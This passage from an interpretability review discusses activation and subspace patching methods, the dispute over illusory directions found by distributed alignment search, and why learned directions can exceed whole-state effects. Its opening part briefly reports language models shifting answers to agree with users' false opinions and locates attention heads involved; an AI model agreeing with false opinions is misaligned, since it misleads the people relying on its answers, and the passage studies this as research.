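The signal looks sparse in Llama and broader in the other two models. Part of this difference could come from counting changed answers, because the recovery needed to change an answer depends on how far the wrong one is ahead. Suppose two models each have heads with recoveries of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, and that these add up. In one model the logit difference is +6 without the opinion and −2 with it, so the answer changes back at a recovery of 2/8 = 0.25, and one head is enough. In the other it is +2 and −6, so the threshold is 6/8 = 0.75, and all four heads are needed even though the signal is equally spread out in both models.

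Redundant heads could also distort the count. Restoring one alone does little, so they enter the cumulative patch late, after heads that matter less, and the signal seems to be spread over more heads than it is. Patching in the opposite direction would reveal them. Another remedy is to add, at each step, the head that helps most given those already restored.

Small chance differences in score can also change a ranking. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that slight changes in scores between paraphrases considerably changed which connections a circuit included, and that a paraphrase sometimes gave a working circuit when the original question didn't. A real difference between models should persist when researchers plot recovery instead of changed answers, and when they choose the heads on one half of the questions and test them on the other.

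Gupta and colleagues provide some independent support for a real difference. Using other questions and cues, they also found that Llama needed fewer heads than Gemma 2 9B. The top eight heads reversed 92% of overturned answers in Llama and 69% in Gemma. Using sixteen heads instead added 2 points in Llama and 19 in Gemma. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over still more heads, with eight reversing 44% and sixteen reversing 58%. But these figures also count changed answers, so they don't rule out an effect of the threshold.

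Removing heads is a less reliable way to compare models of different sizes. In Llama 3.1 70B, Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages, and agreement with false opinions rose by only 3.5 percentage points. Copying in states from the correct-opinion run closed 13.1% of the gap between the runs, compared with 0.7% for random heads. Pandey infers that other heads compensate for the missing ones. That may be right, but the 95% interval for the removal effect ran from −10 to +17 points, so the experiment was too small to distinguish full compensation from a fairly large effect.

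## The dispute over illusory directions in subspace patching

A single attention head or MLP layer can write several kinds of information into the same vector. To isolate one kind, researchers patch only the part of the vector that lies along a chosen direction, which they often train until the patch changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even in a layer that the model doesn't seem to use for the task. The paper calls this an illusion because the patch activates a normally inactive route. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) replied that such routes are a normal feature of networks, and that the test for illusions also rejects correct directions.

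### The formula for one direction

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The projection p of a state onto v measures how far the state extends along v. To calculate it, multiply the matching coordinates of the state and v, then add the results. Patching along v gives the target state the source state's projection and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

patched state = target state + (p_source − p_target) v

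A patch along several orthogonal directions adds one such term for each direction. If the directions span the whole space, this is the same as patching the whole state.

The patch can change the answer only if the two runs differ along v and movement along v affects later layers. Makelov and colleagues point out that two unrelated parts of v can each meet one of these conditions. One part may be disconnected, meaning it differs between the runs but does not affect later layers. The other may be dormant, meaning it could change the answer but has about the same value in both runs. Patching either part alone does nothing. When v combines them, the difference in the disconnected part determines how far the patch moves the state along v, and this also moves the state along the dormant part.

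### A network with three units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. The input weights (1, 0, 1) turn x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1):

output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Unit 1 is disconnected because its output weight is 0. Unit 2 is dormant because it is always 0, although any other value would affect the output. Unit 3 carries the signal.

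Let x = 1 in the target run and x' = 5 in the source run, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 joins units 1 and 2 equally. The projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

| What the patch replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
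| Unit 3 (carries the signal) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction joining units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the joined direction has exactly the same effect on the output as patching unit 3, but it produces a different hidden state. Unit 3 still holds its old value, 1, and unit 2 holds 2, a value no input produces. Comparing effect sizes wouldn't reveal the problem, because patching the joined direction also has the same effect as patching the whole state. For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz stress that the illusion is defined by its mechanism, not by the size of its effect.

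One check that does work here is to patch units 1 and 2 together, but as two separate directions. This gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, because the difference in unit 1 can no longer move unit 2.

### A direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. The main signal that the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers is whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The researchers patched between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names swapped.

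Both prompts call for "Mary", so there is almost no gap between the runs and the usual recovery formula doesn't apply. Instead, copying the position signal should make the model choose "John", because the signal from one prompt points to the wrong name in the other. The measure is therefore the share of the logit difference (LD) that the patch removes:

fall = 1 − (LD patched / LD target)

A fall of 0% means no change, and a fall of 100% means the names are tied. Above 100%, the model favours the wrong name on average.

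They tested the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), which comes after the S-Inhibition heads and before the Name Movers. An earlier study that patched whole components had found no significant contribution from this MLP. In GPT-2 small, the MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which an output matrix converts into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, so there are many possible disconnected directions.

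To find a direction, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until patching along them changes the output as intended. They tested the direction on sentences whose names, objects, places and template did not occur in training. The table also includes a direction trained in the residual stream just after layer 8.

| What the patch replaces at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
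|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The average logit difference before patching was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% fall would leave about 1.9, or odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Patching the whole MLP instead raised the logit difference by 8%. Removing the part of the learned direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that part has no effect alone.

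They also measured the MLP's output along the direction that the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive to. Without the patch, this output depended only weakly on the order of the names. With the patch, the dependence was strong and reversed, so the patch had activated something that was nearly inactive before.

The problem remained when the researchers patched more directions at once. With 100 learned directions in the MLP, the fall was 62%. When they split each direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched all 200 parts separately, it was 17%.

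In their most striking control, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the real MLP did. Random weights can't have learned the name task, so a successful patch at this depth is little evidence that the MLP has learned anything about it.

### The residual-stream direction as a success

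Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as an example of DAS working properly. Removing its disconnected part reduced the fall only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Patching the residual stream helps because it accumulates everything that earlier layers add at the last position, so no earlier signal at that position can bypass the patch. By contrast, the signal from the S-Inhibition heads can pass around an MLP.

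The removal test is less exact here than in the MLP, because later layers together read every dimension of the residual stream. The researchers therefore counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect the queries of the three main Name Mover heads. Other components can still read it, which may be why patching the "disconnected" part alone had an effect of 13.9%.

Other evidence supports the direction more strongly. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it depending on the order of the names, as expected from the known mechanism. The evidence for the direction therefore includes what writes to it and what reads from it, as well as the success of the patch. However, patching it has a larger effect than patching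 the whole residual stream, which is a separate problem with learned directions.

### Editing facts in layers that do not store them

The same argument may explain why a fact can be edited in layers that supposedly don't store it. Meng and colleagues used their noise maps to choose where to change a fact in GPT-2 XL, but a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that such edits also work in those other layers.

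The editing method, called ROME, adds a simple term to an MLP's output matrix W:

new W = W + a bᵀ

For hidden activations u, the edit adds (b · u) a to the MLP's output. A patch along v adds (p_source − p_target) W v. Both change the output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the activations. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along one direction at one token, some edit has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. In that edit, a = (p_source − p_target) W v, and b satisfies b · u = 1 for the target's activations.

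They also approximated real ROME edits by changing the activations along a single direction, which worked well in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer 100% probability. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Such an edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but it is a mistake to infer from its success that the fact was stored in that layer.

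Makelov and colleagues also trained separate DAS directions for 40 pairs of facts, for example to make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". The patches often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect, and so did patching only the connected part of the direction.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". (They are a different team from the one that extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement.) Their main argument applies the removal test to unit 3 of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal. The output weights (0, 2, 1) respond to only part of the direction (0, 0, 1):

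(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

The last vector is disconnected, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If we remove it and use (0, 0.4, 0.2) in the patching formula, the projections of the two runs differ by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The patch therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the hidden state and 0.8 to the output. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

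Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that a faithful representation will usually extend into directions that later weights do not use. The states that inputs produce depend on earlier layers, and nothing forces these states to vary only in directions that later weights use. Standard activation patching also copies differences along the unused directions, and nobody considers that a fault. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP are probably common, but regard them as a consequence of the geometry of representations.

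They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model solves 91.6% of the task. In their earlier work on a larger model, DAS had reached about 85% even on prompts unlike its training data. They therefore interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and argue that a researcher would notice this and report a negative result.

Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the fact experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source run's answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general about where landmarks are. They would instead train on many facts and test on others.

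### What the removal test can detect

The figure of 1.8 depends on a detail of the calculation. The remaining vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch then adds

(4/√5) × (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (0, 1.6, 0.8)

This raises the output by 4, to the full 5. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling makes it disappear. The table compares the outputs for the correct and illusory directions.

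| Direction | Whole direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 (correct) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 joined (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The removal test can't separate the correct direction from the illusory one, with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction even does better. With rescaling, both pass, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part and rescaling turns both directions into that one.

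The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the output matrix responds to 768 dimensions. The fall from 46.7% to 13.5% shows that the two runs differ too little along the connected part to produce most of the effect. Ignored dimensions alone don't explain the fall, because a correct direction can lie partly in them and still keep its full effect after rescaling, as the toy network shows.

Wu and colleagues are still right that a disconnected part isn't by itself a sign of an illusion. A researcher who discards every direction with a disconnected part could reject one that carries the answer, and the resulting map would look falsely diffuse. It is therefore important to state whether the remaining part was rescaled and to use other checks.

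### Flipped answers and logit differences

The figures of 46.7% and 4.2% describe the same patch, and both can be accurate because the correct name usually has a large lead before patching. The question is which figure should count as evidence that the MLP contains a relevant direction.

Wu and colleagues warn that the percentage fall in logit difference can be large even when the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. This isn't what happened on average in GPT-2, where a 46.7% fall from 3.5 is about 1.6 logits. But the published figure is an average of percentages, so sentences with a small initial logit difference could have a disproportionate influence. Reporting the average fall in logits would avoid this.

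Counting flipped answers has the opposite weakness of missing real contributions. Wu and colleagues trained DAS directions in individual attention heads of layer 8, and each head scored 0% on its own. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%. They still conclude that the heads share the position signal, because leaving either of these two out of a joint patch lowered the score most. If a head can contribute while scoring 0%, the MLP direction could have a meaningful effect despite scoring only 4.2%.

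When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got almost the same results as before, flipping 70% of answers with a residual-stream direction and 4% with one in the MLP. Neither team thinks the MLP contributes much to the task. But Wu and colleagues infer that its activations carry hardly any information about the order of the names, while Makelov and colleagues found that the hidden activations do distinguish the order, mainly along the disconnected part of the learned direction. The teams also disagree about whether DAS gave a misleading result in the MLP. A researcher who looked only at flipped answers would probably have dismissed the MLP, while one who looked only at logit differences might have added it to the circuit.

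### Can an effect the network never produces reveal a variable?

The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should describe. Makelov and colleagues hold that a direction represents a variable only if the model uses it in normal runs, which rules out directions that work through a pathway that is active only during a patch. Wu and colleagues find the evidence for such pathways in real language models weak, but they would regard confirmed examples as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

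The toy network shows why measurements alone may not settle this. The joined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4. The opposite combination, (1, −1, 0)/√2, adds (2, −2, 0) and lowers the output by 4. We can therefore say that units 1 and 2 do nothing, or that they contain two active routes that cancel out, so the network calculates x − x + x. Both descriptions predict the same output for every input.

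Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and show that rotating the axes of the hidden layer reverses the roles, so that the joined direction looks like the one that carries the signal. They prefer the original axes in GPT-2 because the alternative would mix an MLP with other components, even though attention heads and MLPs usually seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that strong features would often cancel almost perfectly. Finally, they expect a similar direction in any MLP that lies between two components exchanging information, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the exchange.

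These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on assumptions about which units are meaningful. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the conference version of the paper it answered (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

The choice of units is less arbitrary in nonlinear networks. Grant and colleagues, who include another author of the reply, construct a small network with a hidden unit that is 0 for every natural input. They add the average difference between two classes to two states of one class, which switches both to the other. An ordinary unit produces the switch for one state, but only the normally silent unit produces it for the other. The final decision is the same in both cases, but the hidden units show which route the patch used.

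Grant and colleagues argue that whether such a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. The silent unit is no problem if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer, but it is evidence against a claim that the network normally decides this way.

Part of the dispute can still be tested by experiment. The MLP direction's connected part is dormant only on name-task prompts, so other text might activate it. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a related test of whether ordinary inputs can activate the hidden routes that patches activate. If some do, the route is part of how the network normally works, although not of how it usually solves this task. If extensive searches find no such inputs, the route looks more like a product of the patch.

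Tanyel and Ayvaz also point out that whole-state patching can't show whether an additional effect is an illusion. It does measure how much of the effect the unaltered states produce at that site, which is −8% for GPT-2's MLP under either interpretation.

### Losing an answer along one direction

Someone using a learned direction to find where a misleading remark displaces a correct answer could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the logit difference is +3 for a bare question and −1 after the remark. In one MLP, coordinate A is 4 for the bare question and 0 with the remark, while coordinate B is 1 in both runs. A has no effect on later computation, but each unit of B adds 2 to the logit difference.

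Copying both coordinates from the bare question changes nothing in the output, because only A differs. Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

Raising B by 2 adds 4 to the logit difference and restores it to +3, so recovery is 1. A researcher might conclude that the model loses the answer along this direction in this MLP. That conclusion would be false, because the unaltered MLP contributes nothing to the loss of the answer.

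A successful patch therefore supports the claim that changing the state along this direction can restore the answer. The claim that the model loses the answer there needs more evidence:

- **Patch the whole component at the same site.** A large effect from one direction and almost none from the whole component is a warning sign. It isn't conclusive, because real effects within the component might cancel.
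- **Remove the part that later weights ignore, then rescale.** If the effect disappears, the two runs probably don't differ much along the connected part.
- **Compare the component's output in the two undisturbed runs.** In the example, B has the same value with and without the remark, so it can't explain the change in the answer.
- **Train a direction in a layer with random weights.** If this works as well, the success of DAS says little about what the real layer has learned.

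Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, which also reduces the risk. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and chooses its subspaces without training them to change the output. Its method looks for subspaces whose contents are as independent as possible. In the toy network, this would favour keeping units 1 and 3 together because they always have the same value. Patching them together gives (5, 0, 5), a natural state.

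### More differences for a disconnected direction to use

Prompts that differ in wording probably make this problem worse. In the example, the size of the false effect depends on how much A differs between the runs:

| Difference in A | Change in B from the patch | Change in logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

If the prompts differ in length, tone and vocabulary, DAS can use more differences between them, and some of these are likely to lie in dimensions that don't affect the output of later weights. This is an inference from the patching formula, and neither team tested it by comparing closely matched prompts with prompts that differ more in wording.

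In the fact experiment, Makelov and colleagues found that the disconnected part of each learned direction was similar to the difference between the MLP's activations at the two subjects. DAS therefore seems to have exploited the difference between the prompts. But those prompts differed only in the subject, so the result doesn't show what happens when the wording varies more.

Testing the direction on new questions, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would rule out differences specific to the training questions, but not a difference that every pair shares. If one prompt always contains a remark and the other never does, a disconnected direction that varies with whether the remark is present would work on new questions too.

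If the source run had a neutral remark before the question, both runs would contain a remark, although their activations could still differ in ways that don't change the output of later weights. To test whether differences in wording contribute to the illusion, a researcher could train one direction with bare questions as the source and another with the same questions preceded by neutral remarks, using the same MLP. If they do, the direction trained on bare questions should lose more of its effect when the researcher removes its disconnected part.

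## Learned directions that move the answer more than the whole state does

Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues count as a success lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream at the same position lowered it by only 123.6%. It is odd that patching one part of the state had a larger effect than patching all of it.

In a November 2026 study, Tanyel and Ayvaz point to two published results in which patching a learned direction moved the answer more than patching the whole state did. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ranked seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammar tasks. One task pairs "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators", and the score is how far a patch shifts the log odds from "is" to "are". Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its direction by training, scored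 a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. A sentiment direction that Curt Tigges and colleagues trained in 2024 scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that when a learned direction scores higher than whole-state patching, most of the excess comes from what the training rewards, though researchers tend to read a higher score as a sign that the method has isolated the variable more cleanly. They use whole-state patching as the reference for what the network itself produces at a site because it involves no training.

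### Why the effects of the parts add up

Let Δ be the source state minus the target state, and let w be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference rises with each number in the state. If the change is small, adding a vector v to the target state changes the logit difference by w · v. Whole-state patching adds all of Δ, while patching along a direction d of length 1 adds only (d · Δ) d. The effects are:

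- Whole state: w · Δ
- Direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Δ is the sum of its parts along them, so

w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can move the answer more than the whole state does only if the other directions together move it the opposite way. This is a first-order result, so it ignores any change in the gradient as the state changes.

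Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two numbers, where Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1):

| What the patch replaces | Change in the state | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and w | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Direction perpendicular to the halfway one | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The direction of Δ captures exactly what differs between the runs, but the halfway direction scores higher because it raises the second number, which is the same in both runs. The perpendicular direction lowers that number again, so its negative effect doesn't come from a separate mechanism in the network.

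For one pair of prompts, the best direction is always the halfway one. Its effect, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

where θ is the angle between Δ and w. This gives 1.21 at 45°, 1.50 at 60°, 3.38 at 80° and 6.24 at 85°. At 90° the whole state has no effect but the halfway direction still does, which is the pattern in the dispute over dormant directions.

### A film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B

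Tanyel and Ayvaz use the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" throughout. The other version replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated", and the logit difference compares "terrible" with "great".

Patching the whole state at the readout, the last state before the output, gives a recovery of exactly 1. Patching a single DAS direction in that 896-dimensional state gave a recovery of 2.98, averaged over 100 test pairs and three training runs. To first order, the 895 directions perpendicular to it must together contribute about 1 − 2.98 = −1.98.

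On tasks with two possible answers, the average change of the state was typically 79.7° from the direction that the output reads, so most of the difference between the two runs is nearly irrelevant to the answer at that point. Patching along a direction between these two uses that large difference to push the state along the direction that affects the answer, which is why it can move the answer much more than patching the whole state does.

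One could object that DAS moves the answer more because the state may contain a second signal that opposes the first. Whole-state patching would copy both signals, while DAS would leave out the opposing one and so isolate the variable better. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject-verb agreement, where the benchmark's pairs change the noun as well as its number, such as "senators" and "minister". With pairs that changed only the number, the median recovery of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 with the benchmark's pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the opposing signal, but not some other feature of the plural form.

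### What the training rewards

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, −log P, where P is the probability that the patched run gives to the source run's answer. Suppose the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 0.90. A patch that reproduces this has a loss of 0.105, but a patch that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a direction that overshoots the source run's probability.

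Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective *effect-seeking* if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. A *target-aimed* objective is lowest at a chosen effect. One example is the squared error

(effect of the patch − total effect)²

where the total effect is the full gap in logit difference between the two runs. Overshooting by 2 now costs as much as falling short by 2. Other methods ignore the effect of the patch altogether, such as taking the difference between the average states of two classes.

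They trained single directions at the readout from the same random starting points, changing only the objective to isolate its effect. They used 14 models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and the name task. That gave 1,168 combinations of model and task with enough test data and a clear total effect.

| Objective | Result at the readout, where the whole state gives 1 |
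|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | median recovery of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
| Match the source run's probabilities for all next tokens | median recovery of 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at the total effect | typically within 3.0% of the total effect |

In 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, recovery was reliably above 1 with cross-entropy as the objective. Training ten times as long changed recovery little, so unfinished training doesn't explain the excess. These results are strong evidence that the objective determines the excess at the readout.

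In 37 of the 65 exceptions, the best single direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz found did not reliably exceed the total effect. In the other 28 it did, but training with cross-entropy stopped before reaching it. In 27 of these 28, the target run's answer is "ever", which the models give a probability of about 0.005. Lowering the logit of "ever" further would raise the log odds a lot but barely improve the cross-entropy, because the probability is already so low.

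Testing directions on new examples, as Wu and colleagues advise, doesn't solve the problem, because an overshoot that every example shares carries over to new ones. On new sentence templates for the name task, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 models tested. The overshoot often disappeared when the test data differed more from the training data. For example, directions trained on the film template had a median recovery of 0.83 on other sentiment templates.

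Counting changed answers can hide the larger effect of DAS. In 317 of the 1,103 cases, DAS and whole-state patching both produced the intended answer on every test pair, but DAS moved the log odds further.

### Effects where the whole state has none

Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped 78 tasks in the six smallest models, patching the last token of each part of the sentence at every second layer. DAS trained with cross-entropy moved the answer more than whole-state patching did at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of wording could affect.

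A site can look unimportant when patched alone because it works only together with another. The study therefore also patched each site jointly with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, measured how much the site added, and used the larger of this and its effect alone. Even by this measure, whole-state patching had no clear positive effect at 4,300 sites where DAS did. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median recovery of 0.04, but a tenth were above 0.43.

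Except in the last row, the table shows sites from the film review. The last row is from another template, in which someone hears a doctor mention vaccination and the text ends after "I felt very".

| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
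| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I" after "sweet", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Freezing attention keeps every later attention weight at its value in the unpatched run, so the patched state can still pass on different content but can't make later tokens attend to it more. At "cherished", freezing removed 89% of the DAS effect. Over all sites, it removed 58% of the excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

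The same geometry explains how a direction can attract attention. Let a be the gradient of a head's attention score for the patched token. Whole-state patching changes this score by a · Δ, and the best single direction changes it by

½ (a · Δ + |a| |Δ|)

If the head reads nothing that differs between the runs, a · Δ is 0 and whole-state patching doesn't change the score. Patching along the learned direction still raises it by half of |a| |Δ|. A later token can then attend to an earlier word that it normally wouldn't.

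This can falsely suggest that information is localized at one site. Of the table's three sites at the changed words of the film review, "cherished" at layer 10 scores highest under DAS and lowest under whole-state patching. A researcher who looked only at the DAS scores would conclude that the model holds the sentiment mainly at the verb in layer 10, although the unaltered state there contributes little.

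The error also appears in a published DAS map of Pythia-1b. A sentence that begins "No farmer that…" can continue with "any", while "The farmer that…" continues with "some". Arora and colleagues inferred from the map that the information distinguishing the two moves from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map, whole-state patching confirmed this path, but the strongest DAS site remained at the first word until layer 8. From layer 6 onward, DAS recovered 1.1 to 1.4 at the first word, while whole-state patching recovered at most 0.06. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

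Looking at all the sites instead of the peaks can lead to the opposite mistake, because the many small DAS effects at sites with no whole-state effect make a compact route look diffuse.

Inside the network, training a direction with squared error to match the total effect does not stop it from moving the answer more than the whole state does, because most sites produce only part of that effect. Directions trained this way exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 in recovery, compared with 0.11 for directions trained with cross-entropy. The excess nearly vanished when the squared error instead targeted the site's own whole-state effect, which a researcher has to measure first.

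### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
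3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair. A reader applying it to the table would accept the DAS effect at "sweet", attribute most of the effect at "cherished" to the objective, and reject the effects at "I" and "very" as evidence that the network uses those sites.

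If an answer depends on three sites that are all necessary, patching one or two of them does nothing, so the check would wrongly dismiss all three. The check also patches only the last token of each part of the sentence. It can't detect a misleading direction whose effect happens to equal that of the whole state, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

### The published scores again

The sentiment result is weaker evidence of an effect above 100% than it first seemed. Tigges and colleagues trained the direction at the adjective but patched it at every position of a layer, so the training did not optimize the score they reported. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published 109.8% is compatible with 100%.

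In the grammar benchmark, a sentence can have more tokens than its partner, so Arora and colleagues meant to match the last token of each part. But their released code swapped the two sets of positions. If a part ends at token 3 in the target and token 5 in the source, the code read token 5 of the target and token 3 of the source. The swap made no difference on ten tasks, where the positions coincide, but it affected 12% to 100% of the training pairs on each of the other 19.

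Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the alignment error in the code and repeated those 19 tasks in five models. The difference between class averages had scored 0.58–0.78 times as much as the whole state, and after the correction it scored 0.96–0.98 times as much. DAS still scored 1.9–3.7 times as much as the whole state. The error had made a simple method look much worse than it was, but it didn't cause DAS to outscore the whole state.

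Arora and colleagues warned that DAS can produce arbitrary outputs. In the largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9b, DAS scored 9.95 and a linear probe scored 3.42. After they adjusted for performance on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79.

### Where the first-order theory stops holding

The theory is accurate at the readout in most models. The angle alone, which researchers can measure before training, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%. Gemma-2-9B is an exception because it squeezes its final logits into the range from −30 to 30. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest effect exceeded the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed this cap.

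When a task has many possible answers, a single direction no longer moves the answer more than the whole state does. On the name task with twenty names, no single direction reached the total effect in any model, because different pairs of names need different directions. With 16 directions, DAS exceeded the total effect again.

Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. Freezing attention removed 85% of DAS's effect there, which suggests that attention causes most of the error. An attention weight of 0.01, for example, stays small until its score has risen by about log(1/0.01) = 4.6 and then climbs steeply, which a gradient measured at one point can't capture. The three-step check still works at these sites because it compares measured effects and doesn't use the theory.

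### Patched states outside the natural range

A patch can have a reasonable effect and still create a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues proved this for copied coordinates and also measured it for three common methods in Llama-based models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions, the second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a state as a few active features), and the third is a version of DAS. All three methods produced states that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was.

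That alone doesn't make a result wrong. Suppose later layers depend only on whether a certain number is positive, and that this number is 1 in short prompts and 4 in long ones. Copying the 1 into a long prompt creates an unnatural combination, but nothing downstream changes. This departure is harmless under Grant and colleagues' distinction.

A harmful departure may not show its effects until the context changes. In one small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a patch changes the answer from B to A, as intended. Normally, the network can't give a third answer, C, while its context signal is below 1. After the patch, it answers C as soon as the signal exceeds 0.75, so tests with weaker signals would miss the problem.

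The measurements in language models show that departures are common, but the examples of harm come from small networks built to demonstrate it. The DAS effects at sites where whole-state patching does nothing are closer to evidence of harm in ordinary models, and Tanyel and Ayvaz note their resemblance to those examples. They add that a patch along one direction never changes the state by more than the full difference between the runs. A state can therefore activate a hidden route without being unusually large.

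As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS objective:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from a natural state

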